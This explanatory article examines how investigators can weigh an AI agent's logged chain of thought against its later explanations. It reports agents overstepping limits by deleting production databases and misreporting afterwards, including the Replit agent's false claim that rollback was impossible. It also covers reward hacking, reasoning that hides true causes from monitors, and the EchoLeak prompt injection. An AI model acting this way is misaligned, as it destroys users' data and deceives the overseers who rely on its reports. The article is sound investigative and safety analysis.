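# Logged chain of thought as evidence in AI incident investigations

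## What is a logged chain of thought, and what would an investigator use it for?

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text that a large language model generates while it works towards an answer or an action. Companies use these models to run AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, for example to search the web, edit files, make purchases or change databases. When an agent causes harm, investigators may have two accounts of why it acted. One is the chain of thought from the time of the act, if someone logged it, and the other is the explanation the model gives when questioned afterwards. How much weight each account deserves depends on what the investigator wants to establish and how the account was produced.

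### How an agent produces a transcript

Language models generate text in small pieces called tokens, and each token depends on the text before it. Reasoning models use this to work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from AI companies, institutes and universities, explains that developers explicitly train them to do so. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, the model typically restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. It then draws on this text to produce the answer.

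In an agent this happens many times. An early version of the pattern is *ReAct* (2022), a prompting method in which a model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. An action reaches something outside the model and brings back an observation. A thought has no effect on the outside environment, so no observation follows it. Current agents work in a similar way. The user gives an instruction, and the model generates reasoning and then issues a tool call, a command to outside software. The code around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, runs the command and returns the output. The model may reason again about that output before it issues another call or writes its final message.

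A transcript is the full record of such a run: instructions, reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and messages. An investigator can check some of these parts more thoroughly than others. For example, a database server keeps its own log of the commands it received, so an investigator can compare a logged tool call with an independent record. But the reasoning did not act on anything outside the model, and no other system has a copy to compare it with.

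Many companies that deploy agents can record every tool call an agent makes but never receive the raw trace, meaning the reasoning text exactly as the model generated it. Anthropic returns either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, and no setting returns the original. OpenAI's developer documentation likewise describes the reasoning items in its API as opaque.

### An invented incident

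Suppose a shop asks its coding agent to free disk space on a database server by removing old test data. The agent lists the tables and finds a large one named "orders_copy". The tool output shows the table's size and that it last changed eleven minutes earlier. The model generates a few lines of reasoning: the name suggests a test copy, the instruction covers test copies, and this one takes up the most space. The agent then deletes the table. It held the shop's live orders, because a programmer had switched the shop over to it months before without renaming it. The next morning an engineer asks the agent why it deleted the table, and it answers that it wrongly assumed the table was a test copy, overlooked the recent change and should have asked for confirmation.

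The model generated the trace before there was any damage to explain. The trace then formed part of the text from which the model generated the command, so it could have influenced the deletion, unlike the model's later answer to the engineer. When the model gave that answer, the engineer's question had already made it clear that something had gone wrong. The model also said that the agent had overlooked the recent change, a claim that does not appear in the trace. The claim may be true, but the model may have worked it out by rereading the tool output, which the engineer could have done without its help.

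When an investigator questions an agent, the model may not have access to its earlier reasoning. OpenAI says that, by default, its models from before GPT-5.6 keep only the visible messages from earlier turns, while GPT-5.6 models also keep whatever earlier reasoning is available. The investigator needs to know which setting applied.

Real cases resemble this one. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. The headline of Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* comes from the agent's "confession". In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit had wiped a live database during a code freeze and had admitted to unauthorized actions when its user questioned it. Both confessions are explanations the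 agents gave afterwards, yet they became the best-known evidence about why the agents acted.

### Four questions about any trace

An investigator who obtains a trace should first check whether it is the raw text the model wrote. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, rank the available material by its distance from the model's computation, starting with the closest: internal activations, the raw trace, a processed trace such as a summary, and the explanation that users see. Each step can lose or distort information. A summary may drop hedging and backtracking and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. If the raw trace in the shop's case contained the words "probably a copy, not certain", but the summary recorded only that the agent had identified a test copy, the investigator would miss that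 uncertainty.

Completeness is a separate property, which in the plain sense means that the log includes all the reasoning between tool calls. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test called coverage, which measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. The shop's trace would score fairly well, since anyone who accepted those few lines would delete the table too. But coverage shows only that the written reasons are sufficient for the action, and the model may have acted on other reasons.

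Emmons and colleagues define legibility as whether a human can follow the reasoning. Models learn from human text and tend to use words in the trace much as people do. But Korbak and colleagues point out that this isn't guaranteed, and that a model could in principle give words meanings that no reader could decode.

Even a trace that meets all of these criteria may not reflect what caused the action. The shop's investigator might have an authentic, unbroken record in plain English that mentions the table's name, when the model actually deleted the table because of its size, or because of some habit from training that doesn't appear in the text.

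### Faithfulness and monitorability

Researchers call this last property faithfulness, the degree to which a stated account reflects the factors that actually caused the output or action. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that explanations may never meet a yes-or-no definition, and that a graded one would be more useful. Li and colleagues consider a reasoning step faithful only if the model's activations encode its content and that encoding contributes causally to the output.

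Nobody can read a model's computation directly, so most measurements rely on its behaviour. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a predictor sees a model's answer and reasoning for one question, then guesses the model's answer to a slightly different question. The score is based on how much better the guesses are with the reasoning than without it. If the reasoning includes the factor the model responds to, it should help the predictor foresee what the model does when that factor changes.

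Monitorability is a different property. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define it as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions accurately, for example whether the agent is about to do harm. The monitor is usually another language model. Its success depends on the reader as well as the text: a faithful trace in French is useless to a monitor that knows no French. Their score multiplies two rates,

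g-mean² = TPR × TNR,

where TPR is the share of cases with the property that the monitor catches and TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because its TNR is 0, and random guessing gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In their tests, monitors that saw only the chain of thought did significantly better than monitors that saw only tool calls and final answers, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. That is a good reason to read a trace beside the actions and never alone.

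A trace can have one of the two properties without the other. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does long multiplication and skips writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace omits part of the computation, so it is not fully faithful, but any monitor that knows the same fact can follow it. Li and colleagues also found a difference between the two in experiments. They gave a jury of three language models the code, reasoning, answer and correct reference answer for 59 security problems. For one model's analyses, the jury reached an exact accuracy of 0.42, below the 0.53 it would have scored by always choosing the most common label, although interventions on that model's activations had given some evidence that its stated reasoning was connected to its answers. In another experiment, a monitor correctly identified all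 22 cases in which a false appeal to an expert either had or had not swayed the model. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success doesn't show whether the trace was faithful.

OpenAI's researchers conclude that faithfulness matters to them only as far as it affects monitorability, since full faithfulness is too strict a requirement and hard or impossible to measure. That is sensible for someone who wants to stop an agent in time. A monitor could rightly have flagged the shop's agent for deleting a table without checking it, whatever made the agent pick that table. An investigator, who starts work after the deletion, has to find out why the agent deleted that table, and will recommend the wrong repair if they get the reason wrong.

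### What an investigator may want to show

Claims about an incident depend on the trace to different degrees, and claims about what the agent knew depend on it least. The tool output proves that the time of the last change was in the model's input, even without any reasoning text. If the trace had contained the words "changed eleven minutes ago, perhaps a backup job", the investigator could also say that the model had taken in this information, because it could hardly have produced that detail otherwise. That would be true even if the detail had not affected the decision.

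An investigator needs more evidence to establish intention. Korbak and colleagues report that models which exploit flaws in a test or follow planted instructions often write openly that they are doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A statement like that before the act is strong evidence of a plan. A harmless statement is weaker evidence of a harmless plan, because a model may do some of its reasoning in its activations and write only the part that looks benign. In the shop's trace, the model gives its aim as clearing test data. This is evidence for a mistake rather than sabotage, but it does not rule out sabotage.

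If the table's name caused the deletion, the agent would not have deleted the table under a different name. A single run cannot show this, however clearly the agent mentions the name in the trace. The trace does give the investigator a good hypothesis to test first.

The claim that the agent never considered whether the table was live is the weakest, because it rests only on the log not mentioning the question. For the claim to hold, the log would have to be complete, and the model would have to be unable to consider the question without writing it down. Experiments have found models leaving decisive influences out of their written reasoning, so the omission doesn't show whether the agent failed to consider the question or just didn't write it down.

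### Where the trace fits among the causes of an incident

These claims concern the agent alone, but an incident usually has causes outside it too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes into a chain of system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. This framework borrows from methods in aviation and other safety-critical fields that trace an accident back from an individual's error to the organization's practices. The table applies it to the invented incident.

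| Category | What it covers | Possible cause in the shop's case | Information an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | No confirmation step before a deletion | System prompt, scaffolding logs, documentation, records of changes |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the information available | Vague instruction, misleading table name, permission to delete live tables | User prompts, outside content, tool permissions, state and errors |
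| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or execution | Missed or misread the time of the last change | Reasoning traces, responses and actions |

Ezell and colleagues list reasoning traces, along with the model's actions and metadata such as timestamps, as relevant to all three categories. For cognitive errors, they list nothing else from the log. The only other aid they list is access to the model and its settings, which lets investigators rerun the incident.

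The trace is most useful for telling cognitive errors apart. The shop's agent may have missed the time of the last change (a failure of observation). It may have noticed the time but attributed the change to a backup job (a failure of understanding). Or it may have recognised that the table could be live and deleted it anyway to finish the task (a failure of decision-making). The tool call is the same in each case, so only the reasoning can distinguish them. The fixes also differ. A clearer tool output might prevent the first error but would not stop an agent that saw the risk and went ahead. Ezell and colleagues stress that these categories are for analysis and do not imply a human-like mind, and that written reasoning is not always faithful.

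Ezell and colleagues illustrate the gap with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported to Microsoft in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data. Investigators cannot tell from public information whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues include reasoning traces among the records investigators would need to find out.

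Investigators sometimes need more than a transcript to find a system-level cause. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) describes an analyst investigating a false result from GPT-Researcher, an agent that writes research summaries. The analyst used the log to rule out that the model had made the result up or taken it from manipulated web pages, which left a poisoned knowledge base as the suspected cause. To find where the poisoned data entered, the analyst had to trace how untrusted data could flow through the program's source code, starting from 1,895 candidate function calls.

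The public rarely sees reasoning traces. The main incident databases depend on news articles and voluntary submissions, and Ezell and colleagues found that they do not contain activity logs. Traces can include personal data or trade secrets, companies are unsure what liability they take on by sharing them, and organizations have no secure channel for exchanging them. The framework therefore asks for redacted logs in incident reports, and asks developers to keep complete logs and give them to investigators on request. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, urges insurers to push for reports that cover all three kinds of cause.

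The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is an entry in its public incident monitor. The summary, labeled "AI generated", attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". In the framework, that is a failure of understanding rather than of observation or decision-making, but without the missing reasoning trace, an investigator can only guess which of the three occurred.

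## Why are records made at the time trusted more than later accounts, and do the reasons apply to AI?

If the PocketOS agent's reasoning trace were public, most investigators would probably give it more weight than the agent's confession, because the model wrote it earlier. People also give more weight to earlier human records, for four reasons. Someone who writes a note during an event has had no time to forget it. They don't yet know how things will turn out, so they can't adjust their account to fit the outcome. They usually have less need to defend themselves, because nobody has accused them yet. And if they write notes daily as part of their job, other people rely on the notes and notice mistakes.

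A record can have some of these advantages without the others. A driver who gives a statement minutes after a crash remembers it well, but he already knows the outcome, may want to avoid blame, and doesn't give such statements routinely. A reasoning trace may also have only some of the advantages, so an investigator needs to check for each one separately.

### How courts treat early statements

US courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof of its content, mainly because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. The official notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) list three factors for judging a witness's testimony: perception, memory and narration. An early statement mainly helps with memory. A witness who misreads a number plate will record the wrong number even if they write it down immediately.

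The hearsay exceptions in Rule 803 of the Federal Rules of Evidence include the present sense impression, in which a speaker describes or explains an event while perceiving it or immediately afterwards. The theory is that the speaker has had little time to forget or invent anything. According to *§ 33.04 Present Sense Impressions*, part of a legal treatise, a statement that goes beyond describing or explaining the event suggests that the speaker has had time to think about it. Lawyers originally assumed too that a listener on the spot could check the statement, but the rule doesn't require this. A 911 operator, for example, usually can't see what the caller is describing. John Henry Wigmore, an influential American scholar of evidence law, doubted that timing alone made a statement trustworthy enough.

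Another exception covers statements about the speaker's state of mind at that moment, including motive, intent and plan. It generally doesn't cover statements of memory offered to prove the remembered fact. Under this exception, "I'm going to Boston tomorrow" can be evidence of a plan, but "I went to Boston yesterday" can't prove the trip. The distinction is useful for reading an agent's transcript, where a model may write "I'll delete this table" before it acts and "I deleted that table because it was a test copy" forty steps later. Only the first is a contemporaneous record of the agent's plan.

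The business records exception covers records that an organization makes at or near the time of an event, using information from someone who knew about it. The organization must routinely keep such records, and a judge can still exclude one if the circumstances make it untrustworthy.

In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court limited an earlier version of this exception. Two days after a 1940 accident at a railway crossing in Massachusetts, a railroad official and a representative of the state's utilities commission interviewed the train's engineer, who signed a statement. He died before the trial, and the railroad offered the statement as evidence, arguing that it took such statements in the regular course of business. The Court disagreed because the company's business was running a railroad, and an accident statement is mainly useful in a lawsuit.

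The engineer's memory was only two days old, so forgetting was less of a concern than motive. The appeals court had already discussed motive in *Hoffman v. Palmer*, quoting Wigmore's view that the party offering a record need not rule out every motive to misrepresent, but that a court should exclude the record if a fairly strong motive appears. The judges also pointed to an earlier case in which a streetcar conductor wrote a report immediately after an accident, since even a report written that soon can be meant to protect its writer.

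In England, the best-known discussion of memory and documents is *Evidence based on recollection* (2013), a passage from Leggatt's judgment in Gestmin v Credit Suisse. Leggatt, the trial judge, wrote that people think their memories are more faithful than they are. The law firm Freshfields quotes his advice that judges in commercial trials place "little if any reliance" on witnesses' recollections of meetings and conversations. He preferred inferences from documents and known or probable facts.

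The judgment in *Gestmin SGPS Sa v Credit Suisse (UK) Ltd and Another* (2013) also describes how preparing for a trial affects memory. A witness's statement may go through several drafts, and the witness rereads it months later along with other documents. The witness's memory comes to depend more on this material than on the original experience. A similar problem arises when an agent rereads its log before answering an investigator. Its answer may match the log perfectly, but the match isn't independent support for the log.

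Not all English judges accept Leggatt's approach as a general rule. The Quarterly Medical Law Review's *CXB v North West Anglia NHS Foundation Trust* (2019) reports that Judge Gore urged very great caution about it. He pointed out that Leggatt had not stated a legal principle and had heard no expert evidence about memory. He also warned that the passage seemed more authoritative each time another judge relied on it.

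Documents can have the same weaknesses as testimony. Hill Dickinson's *Encoding of memories, witness and documentary evidence* describes a dispute over what someone had said at a meeting eight years earlier. The judge considered both witnesses honest, and one had written a note within a day of the meeting. The judge had to consider how the science of memory affects even this note. It could record only what its writer had heard and understood, including any misunderstanding.

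### Where the US rule on AI evidence stands

Lawmakers wrote the hearsay rules for people, and the rules probably don't apply to AI output. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that courts deal with hearsay through cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The hearsay exceptions help explain when a record made at the time deserves trust, but they don't give lawyers a ready-made way to get a reasoning trace into evidence.

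Furman chairs the federal committee that drafted Rule 707 to fill part of this gap. The proposed rule would apply when someone offers AI output without an expert witness and a human giving the same evidence would have to meet the standards for expert testimony. The AI output would have to meet the same standards, which require sufficient facts or data, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case.

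According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the public comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Critics argued that the rule could cover routine evidence such as location data, or that it would force litigants to hire expensive experts. The US Department of Justice argued that existing law already covered the problem. Supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties already use AI evidence without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases.

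On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to move the rule forward for now. It also revised the draft, which would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. The revision would need another round of public comment. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts at an October 15 meeting struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from the output of ordinary software. By November 3, Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules.

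Even if the rule takes effect, it may not cover most reasoning traces, because a line in which an agent states its next step doesn't resemble expert testimony the way an AI-written analysis of an accident does. The committee's draft guidance could still help investigators. It advises courts to consider which records the system keeps or deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether anyone has validated the system under conditions similar to those in the case. By that standard, a good result on mathematics problems would be weak evidence that an agent's trace is reliable when the agent manages a database.

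Furman also notes that an opponent might challenge AI output by showing that the system gave inconsistent answers. For an agent, this could mean comparing its reasoning before an action with its explanation afterwards. A contradiction would show that at least one account is wrong, but an investigator would need other evidence to tell which.

### Cockpit recordings and crew interviews

Aviation investigators have long used both records made at the time and later accounts. A cockpit voice recorder captures the crew's speech along with alarms, switches and engine noise. Investigators transcribe the recording and match it against flight data and air traffic control recordings. They also interview any surviving crew about what they saw, expected and meant, which can help explain a remark or a silence. The recording is better evidence of the exact words and their order.

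Neither a record made at the time nor a later account is enough by itself. The US National Transportation Safety Board warns readers not to draw conclusions from its cockpit transcripts alone. A pilot may notice a warning light without mentioning it, so the lack of a comment on the recording doesn't prove that nobody saw it.

Interviews can also fill gaps in a recording. In October 2009, the pilots of Northwest Airlines Flight 188 flew past their destination, Minneapolis, after losing radio contact for more than an hour. Their recorder kept only the last half hour of sound, so by the time they landed it had recorded over the period investigators most wanted to hear. Flight data could show the plane's route but not what had distracted the pilots, who told investigators that they had been using their laptops to discuss a new crew scheduling system.

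An AI agent's reasoning trace resembles cockpit speech in that the agent produces it while working, before any investigation begins. Questioning the agent afterwards is less like interviewing a pilot. The pilots of Flight 188 remembered events that the recorder had lost, but a model may have only the transcript that investigators already have. If so, its answers may help investigators interpret the log, but they can't fill a gap in it.

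### Thinking aloud and explaining causes

A closer human parallel to a reasoning trace is the think-aloud experiment, in which psychologists ask people to say whatever comes to mind as they solve a problem. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can accurately report information they are already paying attention to. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 might say "four sixes are twenty-four, carry the two", because they are working with those numbers at that moment.

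Ericsson and Simon expected less from other kinds of report. If an experimenter asks for reasons, people may have to work out an answer, and doing so can change how they think about the task. People also have little to report about processes that have become automatic. For example, a fluent reader recognizes a word at once but can't describe the steps.

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested part of this theory in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, a meta-analysis of experiments that compared people who spoke during a task with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people performed, though it tended to slow them down. People who had to describe or explain their thinking performed better than those who worked in silence, which suggests explaining changed how they approached the problem.

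This is good evidence that thinking aloud doesn't seriously disturb people's thinking, but it doesn't show that they mention everything that influences them. A person could perform equally well whether thinking aloud or silently, and still never mention a particular influence on their decisions.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected evidence of such omissions in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favored the pair on the far right. When asked why, nobody mentioned its position, and almost everyone denied that position could have affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior using general ideas about what would be a plausible reason. People may still give the right explanation, but often because the real cause was also an obvious one.

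The shoppers gave their reasons soon after choosing, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation for their mistake. They also had no accident to explain. Ericsson and Simon's theory suggests that asking even earlier might not have helped, because the shoppers would have had nothing to report about position if they never paid attention to it. A shopper could accurately say "I'm feeling the fabric of this pair" and then wrongly say that the fabric decided the choice.

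The researchers found the effect of position by looking at many shoppers' choices, and no single shopper's choice could have revealed it. A single run of an AI agent has the same limitation. Recording an explanation earlier protects it from forgetting and hindsight, but it does not give the person or the model better access to the causes of their behavior.

### Which reasons apply to a reasoning trace

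The advantage that applies best to AI is that the record is written before the outcome is known, since an agent's reasoning before a tool call can't depend on the result of that call. An agent's transcript also records the order of events, so if nobody has altered the log, an investigator doesn't have to decide whether to trust a written date, as they would with a human diary.

This protection applies to one action at a time. If the shop's agent had deleted two tables, its reasoning before the second deletion could already reflect an error message from the first. The investigator should therefore find the last reasoning before the action being investigated and treat anything after the result as a later account. Even the earlier reasoning may contain a prediction, because a model can foresee that a deletion might cause trouble without knowing whether it will.

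Human memories fade and change, but a model that still has its earlier reasoning in its input can quote it word for word the next day. The logged trace is then no fresher than the text the model uses for its later answer. If the software has removed the earlier reasoning, the logged trace may be the only record of it. In long runs, some agent software replaces older text with a summary, so later reasoning may rely on an incomplete account of what the agent did earlier.

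Whether a trace is free of self-justification depends partly on how the developer trained the model. A model has no job to lose or lawsuit to fear, and before an accident it has nothing to excuse. But training that rewards reasoning for looking careful or harmless could have an effect similar to a human motive, making the model write reassuring text in every run, even before anything has gone wrong. A trace written before the accident would then be no more protected from this bias, because the training came earlier still.

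Wigmore's approach to motive suggests a reasonable standard for traces. An investigator can't rule out every influence of training on a trace, and requiring that would mean discarding all traces. But if the developer's records show that the developer rewarded harmless-looking reasoning, the investigator should give little weight to a harmless explanation in the trace. An openly stated plan to break the rules would still deserve attention, since that kind of training would make such a statement less likely.

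Routine production is a better reason to trust some parts of a trace than others. Reasoning models write traces as part of their normal work, whether or not anything goes wrong. The trace is therefore more like a railroad's operating records, under the distinction in Palmer, and the agent's confession is more like the engineer's statement. But routine makes business records reliable largely because people use them and find the errors, as when a customer complains about a wrong invoice and the company corrects it.

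Routine use also exposes some errors in a reasoning trace. If the model writes the wrong file path and then uses it, the next command will probably fail. But if the shop's agent gave the wrong reason for choosing a table, it could still delete the table and finish the task without any sign of a mistake. Routine use is therefore a reason to trust the trace on file names, numbers and intermediate results, but it gives much less support to the model's stated motives.

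Ericsson and Simon's work suggests a similar division, although they studied human attention and a language model may have nothing equivalent. A mention of the table's size shows that the model took in that information, but "because of its size" is a claim about a cause and needs different evidence, even when both appear in the same sentence.

In Ericsson and Simon's account, people who think aloud mostly put into words thoughts they would have had anyway. A trace has an advantage over most such reports because a reason that a model writes down can itself help produce the action. But the shop's agent wrote down both the table's name and its size, and investigators can't tell from the order of the text which one mattered. They may be able to test this by running the agent again with a different table name, whereas they can't put a pilot back in the same cockpit with the same memories and change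 one detail.

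## What does a model do when it is asked afterwards why it acted?

When someone asks a model why it acted, the model generates its answer the same way it generated the action, by continuing the text in its context, which is everything the software has sent it as input. Ordinary use doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so they hold no record of the incident. Anything the model reports about the incident must therefore come from the context or be a guess.

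### How the software puts the question to the model

According to OpenAI's developer guide, each request to a model is independent, so to continue a conversation, the developer's software must either resend the earlier messages or give the ID of an earlier response that OpenAI has stored. OpenAI keeps these responses for 30 days by default, and developers can turn storage off. An investigator who wants to question the model in its original context two months later may therefore need the developer's own copy of the conversation.

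In the shop's case, the software would send the model the instruction to free disk space, the list of tables, the deletion command, its result and the engineer's question. It might or might not include the reasoning from before the deletion. The model may then reason again before it replies. This new reasoning is about how to answer the engineer, and an investigator who finds it in the log shouldn't mistake it for the reasoning behind the deletion.

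The engineer can't tell from the reply where each part came from. "I assumed it was a test copy" reads the same whether the model took it from its earlier reasoning or inferred it from the table's name.

### If the earlier reasoning is still in the context

Whether a model can see its earlier reasoning depends mostly on which model it is. The table shows the defaults described in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* and in Anthropic's documentation.

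| Models | Reasoning the model can see after the user sends a new message |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | All available reasoning from earlier turns |
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | None from earlier turns |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, Fable and Mythos models | All reasoning from earlier turns that the software sends back |
| Earlier Claude Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku models up to 4.5 | None from earlier turns |

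The rules for keeping earlier reasoning in the conversation have changed quickly. An older version of Anthropic's documentation, *Understanding the context window*, says that the API automatically strips it. Developers can override some of the defaults. For OpenAI's models, an investigator can check which setting applied by looking at a field in each response.

If its earlier reasoning is still in context, the model may have a better record of why it acted than the engineer questioning it. Anthropic's API gives the developer's software an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The software sends this copy back with the next message, and Anthropic's server decrypts it for the model. The engineer sees only a summary or an empty field, and so cannot check the model's quotations from its earlier reasoning against the original.

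Anthropic warns that several of its newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, might refuse if an engineer asks them to reproduce their internal reasoning in an answer. It tells developers to read the reasoning summaries instead.

Even an exact quotation would only repeat the trace. The model may also leave out a part that makes it look worse, or present a passing remark as the main reason.

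### If the software has removed the reasoning

While an agent works through a series of tool calls, both companies' systems keep its reasoning available because the model needs it to continue. Anthropic treats the whole series as a single turn, which ends when the model completes its response. On its older models, the API strips all earlier reasoning once the user sends a message that isn't a tool result. An investigator's question, such as "Why did you delete that table?", therefore removes the best material for answering it, and the model has to work out a reason from the visible record, such as the tool output and the deletion command.

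An OpenAI experiment gives some idea of how much a model loses when its earlier reasoning is discarded. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules an AI agent has to work out by playing. The official test software discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and once the history grew too long, it dropped the oldest moves as well. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol could see a record of its moves with brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to interpret the game again at every move.

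OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped history with summaries. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as much text. OpenAI noticed that the model spent less time thinking before each move once it had access to its earlier reasoning.

This suggests that a model can't easily reconstruct its earlier thinking from a list of its actions. But the runs behind the two headline scores differed in both settings, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning. OpenAI also measured how well the model played and didn't ask it to explain past moves. Explaining one deletion might be easier than rebuilding a strategy for an unfamiliar game.

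Reasoning can also disappear when the developer's software replaces a long history with a summary, a method Anthropic calls simple compaction. If the shop's software had done this after the deletion, the model would have answered the engineer without any detail the summary omitted, such as the time of the last change.

An engineer can even cause the earlier reasoning to be lost by trying to help. Suppose the shop adds "never delete a table without asking" to the agent's standing instructions and then asks about the accident. Some newer Claude models check whether the text before each piece of reasoning has changed. Adding the rule would make that check fail, and the API would either reject the request or answer without the reasoning, depending on the settings. If the model answered, it would also see the new rule and might say it broke a rule that didn't exist at the time. An investigator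 should therefore question the agent before anyone changes its instructions, or restore the original ones first.

### If a fresh copy reads the log

An investigator can also open a new conversation with the same model, paste in the log and ask why the agent acted as it did. The new copy has the same weights as the agent, but all its information about the incident comes from the log. Its answer is an interpretation of the log, and most people would treat it as one.

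Asking the model in the original conversation may have no advantage over this. If the software has removed the earlier reasoning, that model also has only the visible record. It will probably answer in the first person, because the record shows the actions as its own, and "I assumed" sounds more like testimony than "the agent probably assumed", even though both answers rest on the same evidence.

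A fresh copy can even be more useful. The investigator can cut the log off just before the deletion, so the model doesn't know the outcome, and ask what the agent appears to be planning. They can also ask several copies the same question in different words. If the copies give different reasons, the log probably doesn't show which is right, and a confident answer from any one of them deserves little weight.

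### If a different model answers

Sometimes the model that answers is not the one that acted. A user may switch models mid-conversation, or the software may do it automatically, as when a safety filter blocks a request and a backup model takes over. The chat continues as before, and the new model may accept responsibility for the earlier model's actions.

The new model may also lack the old one's reasoning. Anthropic says only the model that produced the reasoning and certain other models can read it. Claude Fable 5.1 can read Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning on Anthropic's own API, but Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's, so switching from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 drops the earlier reasoning. Anthropic says it restricts moving reasoning to less capable models as part of its effort to stop other developers from training their systems on Claude's output.

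A different model can still help an investigator read a log, and a more capable one may notice things the original missed. But it was trained differently from the model that acted, so its account of what it would have done is weak evidence about that model. An investigator should find out which model wrote an explanation before using it.

### How the question shapes the answer

The question is part of the text the model generates its answer from, so the question's assumptions can end up in the answer. If the engineer asks "Why did you ignore the warning that the table was in use?", they imply that there was a warning and that the agent noticed it and chose to carry on. The tool output in the shop's case showed only that the table had changed eleven minutes earlier. If the model apologized for ignoring the warning, it would be repeating all three claims from the engineer's question.

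Training may make this worse. Developers train chat models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers, and someone who has just lost a database may prefer an apology to a correction.

The questioning in the Replit case was far from neutral. The software engineer Sean Goedecke writes in *Do not yell at the language model* that the user, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, "really laid into" the agent and asked it for a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support team. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that Lemkin also asked it to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale. The agent admitted to "a catastrophic error of judgement". Without the full conversation, it's hard to tell how much of this language came from the agent and how much echoed its user.

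An investigator will learn more from questions that don't assume fault and have answers in other records. For example, the engineer can check the log for the answer to "What information about this table did you receive before the deletion?" "Which instruction did you apply?" is also fairly safe, because the model has to point to a piece of text. The investigator can't check answers about feelings or regrets.

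### What the Replit agent got wrong

Lemkin had been building an app with Replit's agent for about a week when the agent deleted his live database. He published the agent's statements in a series of posts starting on July 18, 2025. Outside evidence settled some of the agent's claims but not others.

The agent's confession was essentially right that it had run unauthorized commands and deleted the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called this unacceptable.

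The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried a rollback and it worked. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described the feature as covering database changes. Masad said the company also had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

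This false claim could have done more harm than a wrong explanation of the deletion. Lemkin seems to have believed it at first, and a user who accepted it might have given up on recovering the data. The agent could have found the right answer in the documentation, without remembering anything. It stated the false claim as confidently as its accurate admission about the deletion, so a reader couldn't tell from the tone which statement was true.

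The agent's statement that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", reported by Fortune, also sounds exaggerated. On July 17, the day before he announced the loss, Lemkin wrote that he was three and a half days into his latest project. Some of the data may have been older, but the app itself had not taken months to build on Replit.

The agent also said it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. This is the only one of these statements that offers a cause, and the hardest to check. Logs could show whether the queries returned nothing, but not whether the agent panicked or whether anything resembling panic led to the deletion. People often describe their mistakes this way, and a model trained on their writing could produce the same explanation without having been in any such state.

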